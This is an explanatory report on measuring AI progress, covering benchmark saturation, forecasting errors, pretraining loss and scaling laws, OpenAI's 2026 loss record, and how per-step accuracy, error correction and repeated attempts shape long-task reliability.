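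Later evidence contradicts the broader suggestion that progress was mostly an artefact of benchmarks. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Models could not have memorised these solutions, because nobody had solved the problems before. Todd also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. This shows that customers were willing to pay, although revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as usefulness.

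The founder had also named the video game Pokémon as a test to watch, because it requires a model to remember what it did half an hour earlier. Claude was playing it badly at the time. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, and a month later Claude Fable finished a remake of the game in about 50 hours.

None of this shows that the founder was wrong about the models of early 2025. Models also still do worse on some paid work than on public benchmarks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, less than half the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. However, Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they may just be harder.

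### How quickly FrontierMath was used up

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in less than two years. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3, and 40.7% by the end of that year. By September 2026 it was 94%.

In August 2025, Todd forecast that the score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was more optimistic than most forecasts from the panel Todd had joined, but the 2026 figure was out of date within five months. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that date.

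Todd gives two main reasons for these misses. One was uncertainty about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. The other was a failure to appreciate that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%. This describes the lower part of an S-shaped curve well, since log-odds rise by about 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The pattern can't continue higher on the curve, because a score of 60% can't double.

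FrontierMath's progress also looks steadier in log-odds than in percentage points. The score rose about 39 points during 2025 and another 53 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In log-odds, the gains were about 3.5 and 3.1, or 0.29 and 0.35 a month, so progress was still somewhat faster in 2026. The 2025 rate is uncertain because the starting score of 2% represents only about six problems. Starting from o3's 24% instead would make the 2025 gain much smaller and the acceleration larger.

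Todd's wider review of 18 months of forecasts found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054.

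Some forecasts were accurate. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, though the forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. Forecasters had also expected little effect on economic output and employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right, so people had been more surprised by benchmark scores than by the economy.

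### Why replacement tests cost so much

Few people can write and check the questions that a harder test needs. Such a test is especially expensive to build if the builders also time people on each task. METR uses these timings to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $800,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks and building their automatic checks. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

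The measurement becomes imprecise without longer tasks. In early 2026, the longest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

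Checking the tasks also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's original selection for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews and still missed at least 82 faulty tasks. Public code was easy to collect, but using it led to hidden requirements and leaks. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, which it acknowledges takes far more resources. Better models can reduce some of this work by inspecting instructions, running checks and flagging suspicious tasks for people to review.

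A test made of unsolved problems needs no secret answer key. Epoch AI has built a successor to FrontierMath from open research problems in mathematics. However, each problem is a fair test only once, because later models may learn the published solution in training. Comparing several generations of models would require testing them all at the same time or finding new problems of similar difficulty.

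## From training loss to test scores

Developers also track progress with pretraining loss, which requires no exam questions or answer key. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text, usually text the developer kept out of the training data.

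Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

loss = −( ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T ) / T,

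where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token and T is the number of tokens. If three tokens had probabilities of 50%, 90% and 20%, the loss would be 0.80, the same as if the model had given each of them 45%. Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and OpenAI calls the loss itself "log-perplexity".

### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers put more computing power into pretraining. A common formula for this, known as a scaling law, is

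L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b),

where L(C) is the loss of a model trained with computing power C, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of models. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody could be certain that Raschka's sentence would end in "chocolate". The other term, a · C^(−b), is the reducible loss.

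If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the original computing power. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and lowers the loss by less, so a chart of loss against computing power flattens even when the formula holds perfectly.

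Whether an 11% cut in reducible loss matters to a user depends on which tokens the model gets better at predicting. If the reducible loss is 0.5, the cut lowers the total loss by about 0.05. Spread evenly over all tokens, that gain would raise the probability of a typical token from 50% to 53%, and few users would notice. But if the whole gain came from one token in 50, the probability of those tokens could rise from 5% to 76%. If they were the names and numbers that answer factual questions, the model would go from usually wrong to usually right. An evenly spread gain can also matter on long tasks, where small improvements at each step add up.

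### From loss to a multiple-choice score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a predictable loss becomes an unpredictable test score. The paper starts with a model's loss on the right answer to a single question. Converting this loss into a probability changes nothing important, since a lower loss always means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability.

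The trouble begins when the marker considers only the listed options. The model also gives some probability to text that is not among them, so the marker ignores that text and rescales:

share of right option = p(right) / [ p(right) + p(all wrong options) ].

The model gets the mark if the right option has the largest share. Here is an invented example with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
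|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 20% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 1% | 25% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 1% | 5% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Right option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer ten times as much probability as the smaller model does, but it is marked wrong because the probability of one wrong option has risen even more. The larger model may have learned a common misconception that the smaller one had not. Anyone forecasting the score would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

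Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the amount of computation used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options, and the correlations weakened further when answers were scored as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

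Switching to the Brier score did not make results predictable again, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answer options. This qualifies the 2023 paper on emergence by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which had used the Brier score to turn jumps in performance into smooth curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help forecasters. But across questions where the right option had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Free-answer tests avoid this problem because they list no options, though exact-match marking can also make scores jump.

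### When loss predicts scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks to see how often test scores follow loss predictably. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, scores closely fitted a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores jumped, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit or got worse as loss improved.

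The text used to measure loss also mattered. Some of the models had trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes computer code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the C4 models appeared to get much better scores for a given loss. A likely reason is that training on code had lowered the RedPajama models' loss on code without helping them on HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection seemed better.

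Lourie and colleagues then compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project. On Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell in the first project but improved predictably in the second, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores in the second project showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% success rate therefore applies only to one collection of models and tasks, and it counts a noisy improvement as a failure.

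Other researchers have predicted scores from loss successfully. According to Lourie and colleagues, several projects found that two models with the same loss tend to get the same test scores, even if one is larger and the other has trained on more text. In the best cases the scores fit a formula such as

score = A · exp(k · loss) + B,

where A, B and k are constants fitted to smaller models. With A = 400, B = 25 and k = −1, a fall in loss from 3.0 to 2.5 adds 13 percentage points and a further fall to 2.0 adds 21. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since with these values it would give scores above 100% once the loss fell below about 1.7.

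Predictions of test scores from loss work best when the models have the same training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that loss corresponds to capability if the data stays fixed, even when the model's size, architecture and tokenizer all change. Predicting an average over dozens of benchmarks, as Gadre and colleagues did, also helps, because an average can follow a clear trend when the individual tasks do not. The models must also already score above chance, as Du and colleagues' MMLU results showed.

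Those conditions suit a developer who trains several small models and wants to know how a larger one will do with the same data, but they are poorly suited to comparisons across years, because developers keep changing the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined typical model designs from 2019 to 2025 with typical training data from the same years. They judged the results by average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data. Better data cut the computing power needed for the same scores by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The training runs were small, and the split may differ at the scale of leading models. But if data is the main source of progress there too, the relation between loss and scores will keep shifting.

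### OpenAI's loss record

Developers rarely publish the losses of their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and OpenAI measured each on the same held-out text from its codebase.

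overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. A modest improvement in prediction therefore accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do, although later training and longer reasoning probably contributed to the mathematics as well.

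METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses by release date and finds that the trend changed in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

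More computing power alone could explain this only if OpenAI had previously been increasing it slowly. Under the scaling law, making loss fall seven times as fast from a given level means raising the yearly growth factor of computing power to the seventh power. If the computing power used in pretraining had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold a year. If it had been growing by 50% a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold a year. Better data and training methods could also lower the loss, reducing the computing power required.

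A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers an explanation along these lines in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, much of the rapid fall came from catching up, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has done so. gw does not claim to be certain, but prefers this explanation unless a better one is found.

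Some evidence supports this view. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It also notes that GPT-5.5, released after the trend changed, had about the same loss as the older and unusually large GPT-4.5. So part of the 2026 drop in loss only brought OpenAI's main models to a level GPT-4.5 had already reached. But GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss, and less than a year of data is too little to show whether the faster rate of improvement will last.

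The measurements may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text, but it calls this an unlikely explanation for the acceleration. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 300 tokens under the old system and a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If the new system divides the same passage into 270 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the loss per token is 1.00. Without a correction, such a change would have hidden some of the progress made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

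The record is also hard to translate into test scores. The held-out text came from a codebase, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code, which would help less with law or medicine. The points gained on a test also depend on how hard it is for the models, so the sevenfold acceleration does not mean that benchmark scores should rise seven times as fast.

Readers also cannot use the published figures to rank developers. Anthropic released its own loss curve in December 2026, but the two companies used different text and different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

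### Gains that pretraining loss does not show

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as writing code that passes its checks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. It describes the base model, so it stays the same however much the finished model improves.

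The benefit of longer reasoning at answer time doesn't show up in the loss either. Loss measures how well the model predicts each token of an existing text without working through any steps first. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to "408" as the next token after "17 × 24 =", but gets the answer right 90% of the time when it can write out the steps. The loss reflects only the 10%, even if users let the model reason before answering.

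*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at the loss would have seen little progress between the two models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the industry's best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributes this acceleration to OpenAI's models and finds no similar change in Anthropic's until late 2025. OpenAI's benchmark results were therefore improving faster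 while its pretraining loss was nearly flat, so "scaling has slowed" was a fair description of the loss but a false one of the benchmark results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also cautions that the effects of reinforcement learning, reasoning and greater use of computing power at answer time are hard to separate, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

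In 2026 the pattern reversed, and OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend while ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's possible explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. A model that gains a lot from long reasoning can score high on benchmarks even with a mediocre base model. Its successor may have a much better base model but gain less from reasoning, so its scores would rise less than the fall in loss suggests. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

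Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses downloadable reasoning models to estimate how much progress the loss doesn't measure. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores for downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best score rose by 10 points in a year, newer models with no improvement in loss would still gain about 5. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of training text. Ivanov is unsure whether it also applies to the leading companies' private models, particularly if those companies agreed to limit pretraining and focused on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead.

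## How small gains per step lengthen the tasks a model can finish

Pretraining loss scores single tokens, and many benchmarks score single short answers. Useful work often takes hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short tests make progress look slower than it is, because a tiny gain on each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

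### The formula for horizon length

The argument starts from step accuracy, the chance that a model performs one step of a task correctly. If that chance is always p, the model completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ, as with the multi-part questions discussed earlier. Horizon length, H, is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate, s. Solving pᴴ = s gives

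H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues use it to build intuition, but their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

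When a model's per-step accuracy p is close to 1, its horizon at 50% success (the length of task it can finish half the time) is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. On a test of 1,000 single steps, a model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gets only nine more right, but its horizon grows tenfold.

Steady growth in horizon length can therefore look like a slowdown on a short test. If the horizon doubles every year from 1 step to 32, step accuracy must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 21 points to 2.

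The same arithmetic can support pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in his slides for a 2023 debate, including one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it in 37% of attempts.

### The running-sum experiment

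Some researchers had taken failures on long but simple puzzles as evidence that language models cannot reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models had the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out. To test this, they gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running sum and report the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The model did not need outside knowledge or a plan of its own.

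The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all of which answered without reasoning first. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, 86% of its runs would still have been free of errors at that point.

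A one-step test would have shown almost no difference between five of the seven models, although horizon length increased substantially with size in both families. The gains showed no sign of diminishing, but Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. Some of the measured errors came from the scoring rule. The researchers accepted only the total, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 sometimes wrote out the whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90".

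### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately by checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the model's exposure to its own mistakes.

To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in the same pattern, and a record full of wrong totals makes another wrong total a plausible continuation.

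Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was error-free, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors. This self-conditioning persisted in larger models, perhaps because they are also better at picking up patterns from their context.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain why the horizons were so short. Horizon length counts the steps before the first error, before the model has any errors of its own to be influenced by. The early failures must have other causes, such as the difficulty of keeping track of the total. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model can still succeed after an error, because it makes recovery harder.

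### What reasoning before answering changed

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the record left out their earlier reasoning.

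Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still did worse when the conversation history contained many errors. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. Removing older turns also helped, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single message. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions without it, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. In the latest version of the paper, the longest lists that leading models could add up with at least 80% success were:

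| Model | Steps in one message | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's horizon is 18 times Gemini's. The exact horizons are uncertain because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 runs per model. With 20 runs, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

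### When agents can repair their errors

The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent that notices a failed command can try another. Suppose it repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm. The horizon at 50% success is then roughly

H = 0.69 / [ (1 − p) × (1 − r) ].

At 99% step accuracy, an agent that repairs half its errors has a horizon of 138 steps instead of 69, and one that repairs nine in ten has a horizon of about 690. A test that scored each step separately would not show this improvement.

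How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The share was 72% for software repair but 19% for a set of command-line tasks. In software repair, agents usually didn't notice the mistake by reasoning alone, but failing tests exposed it. In the command-line tasks, agents often noticed that something was wrong but could not fix it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to the feedback available, although the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

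Serval (2026) shows in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* how much outside information can help. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, without reasoning, processed a long list of records and numbered each one. Serval secretly added 10 to the count in the model's record of its own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

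Newer agents still need error messages. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for AI agents, most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected a command, though one received 468 rejections for invalid sites before succeeding with seven commands. Agents were more likely to miss details when no error message prompted them.

Self-correction without outside feedback is less reliable, and a more accurate model may not be better at it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to spot. After correction, about 5% of its answers were still wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

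### When errors are correlated

When errors cluster, as they did on *OctoBench*, more runs are free of mistakes than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right and attempts a 100-step task. If its errors are independent, 37% of runs will have no errors. If they come in bursts of about ten, roughly 90% of runs will have no errors, because the same number of errors falls in far fewer runs.

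Errors also cluster. In software repair, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was correct, and 40.4% when it was wrong. For the command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This does not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult part of a task could produce several in a row. The altered records used by Sinha and colleagues are better evidence of cause, though they come from a much simpler task.

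An agent can also perform a step correctly and still get a wrong result because it started from an earlier mistake. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, found that these inherited errors were the most common type of failure specific to long interactions.

Correlation also determines whether voting helps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy and the current position and chose one move. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

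If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the wrong answers all agree and the votes are independent, the right answer wins a contest with a margin of k votes with probability

1 / [ 1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ ].

At p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. A model with the same step accuracy and no voting would have a horizon of 693 steps. The actual system completed the puzzle without an error.

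Voting fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake, because the wrong answer then wins. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves attracted repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds to settle. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of confused reasoning. The method also needs someone to divide the work into small steps with answers that are easy to compare, which is much harder for most jobs than for a puzzle with a known solution.

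Sinha and colleagues got only a marginal gain from voting on their running-sum task. One difference is that their model received the whole conversation, including any earlier errors, while each call in the Hanoi system received only the current position.

A single model can also carry exact information through a long task without voting on its steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic code through 196 dependent tool calls, passing four large numbers from each call to the next. With one company hosting the model, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right, or 62%, which implies a step accuracy of 99.75% under the formula. But another 71 sessions ended without an answer, some of them abandoned development runs. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20% and the implied step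 accuracy to 99.2%, more than tripling the error rate per step.

### When one hard step blocks the rest

Improving routine steps does little for a task that depends on one difficult step. Suppose a task has 99 routine steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one hard step with a 20% chance. The model completes the task 18% of the time. Cutting the error rate on the routine steps by 90% increases this to only 20%, whereas improving the hard step to a 60% chance of success instead increases it to 54%.

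*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, treats longer tasks as harder because they are more likely to contain an especially hard step, and it assumes that the hardest step decides the outcome. If H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length n is H / (H + n). This falls much more slowly on long tasks than pⁿ does. The post acknowledges that a model can also fail on an easier step, which the formula leaves out.

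Toby Ord has proposed another alternative. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate explained agents' results on a set of research and engineering tasks, with length measured by the time a person would need. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord abandoned that view after a new analysis showed the failure rate falling during a task. The revised formula is

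success = 0.5^(xᵏ),

where x is the task's length divided by the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate means k = 1, but for AI agents k was about 0.6. The three models agree at x = 1 and diverge elsewhere:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Hardest step decides | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
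| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% | 6% |

If the failure rate does fall, the simple formula underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. The rate can fall even if agents don't improve as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk of failure and the other half carry a 10% risk at every step. The overall failure rate starts at 5% per step and then declines, because a growing share of the surviving runs are on the easy tasks.

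### Evidence from long tasks in 2026

Small differences per stage still compound in newer benchmarks. For *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 command-line tasks, most of them with six stages that depend on one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the stages it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Their rates of passing all six stages were 47% and 16%. These rates closely match p⁶, but this does not confirm the formula's assumptions, because the researchers calculated the average from the same stage success rates that produce the final result.

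Tasks differ substantially in how likely models are to fail them. Huang and colleagues ran six models twice on each task, and on 29 of the 90 tasks with complete results, every model failed. If each model's chance of success on every task equaled its overall success rate, we would expect less than one such task. Some tasks evidently contain obstacles that current models rarely overcome.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, found a similar concentration. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, completed or nearly completed 37 of 77 tasks within three hours, but 24 tasks were too hard for every model. Half of those 24 required diagnosing and repairing a faulty analysis, and Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was sustained debugging, not a missing final step. GPT-6 Astra finished five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although their average partial-credit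 scores were close, at 69% and 67%.

Performance can also depend on the harness. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks fell to about a fifth of its short-task level when the scene had 13 steps. The model's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness.

Step counts are hard to compare across benchmarks because agents can combine several operations in one command. Huang and colleagues told agents how many turns they had and looked for the smallest limit under which the agents could succeed. Of 296 automatically generated tasks that a model had solved, 94% needed no more than three turns. On one of these benchmarks, the published average was 16 turns, but at least half of the solved tasks needed only one. A model that completes such a task in 16 turns has not shown that it can carry out 16 dependent steps.

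## Average success, reliability and robustness

A success rate is an average, and agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of a benchmark's tasks and always fails the others, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task. A tester who runs each task once will score both at about 80%. Running each task several times reveals the difference:

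| Attempts at each task | A solves every time | B solves every time | A solves at least once | B solves at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% | 80% | 99% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% | 80% | nearly 100% |

A user can learn which tasks not to give agent A. Agent B might fail at any task, but it will usually succeed on a second or third try.

### Counting every attempt or the best one

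Testers call the share of tasks that a model solves on all of k attempts pass^k, and the share it solves on at least one of k attempts pass@k. If p is the model's chance of solving a particular task and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks,

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. Suppose a model solves a task in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs. Four of the ten contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

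The "at least once" measure, pass@k, suits work in which someone can easily pick out a good attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, for example, so nine failed attempts do little harm if the tenth succeeds. Without such a check, the user has several answers and no way of knowing which is right. The "every time" measure, pass^k, suits work in which each attempt takes effect, such as giving refunds to customers. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Agent B's pass^k is 51% for three attempts and about 1% for twenty.

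Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, ran each question three times, and counted it as solved only if all three answers were right. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra had similar pass@3 scores, each answering about three-quarters of the questions correctly at least once. But Kimi answered only 45% correctly all three times, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

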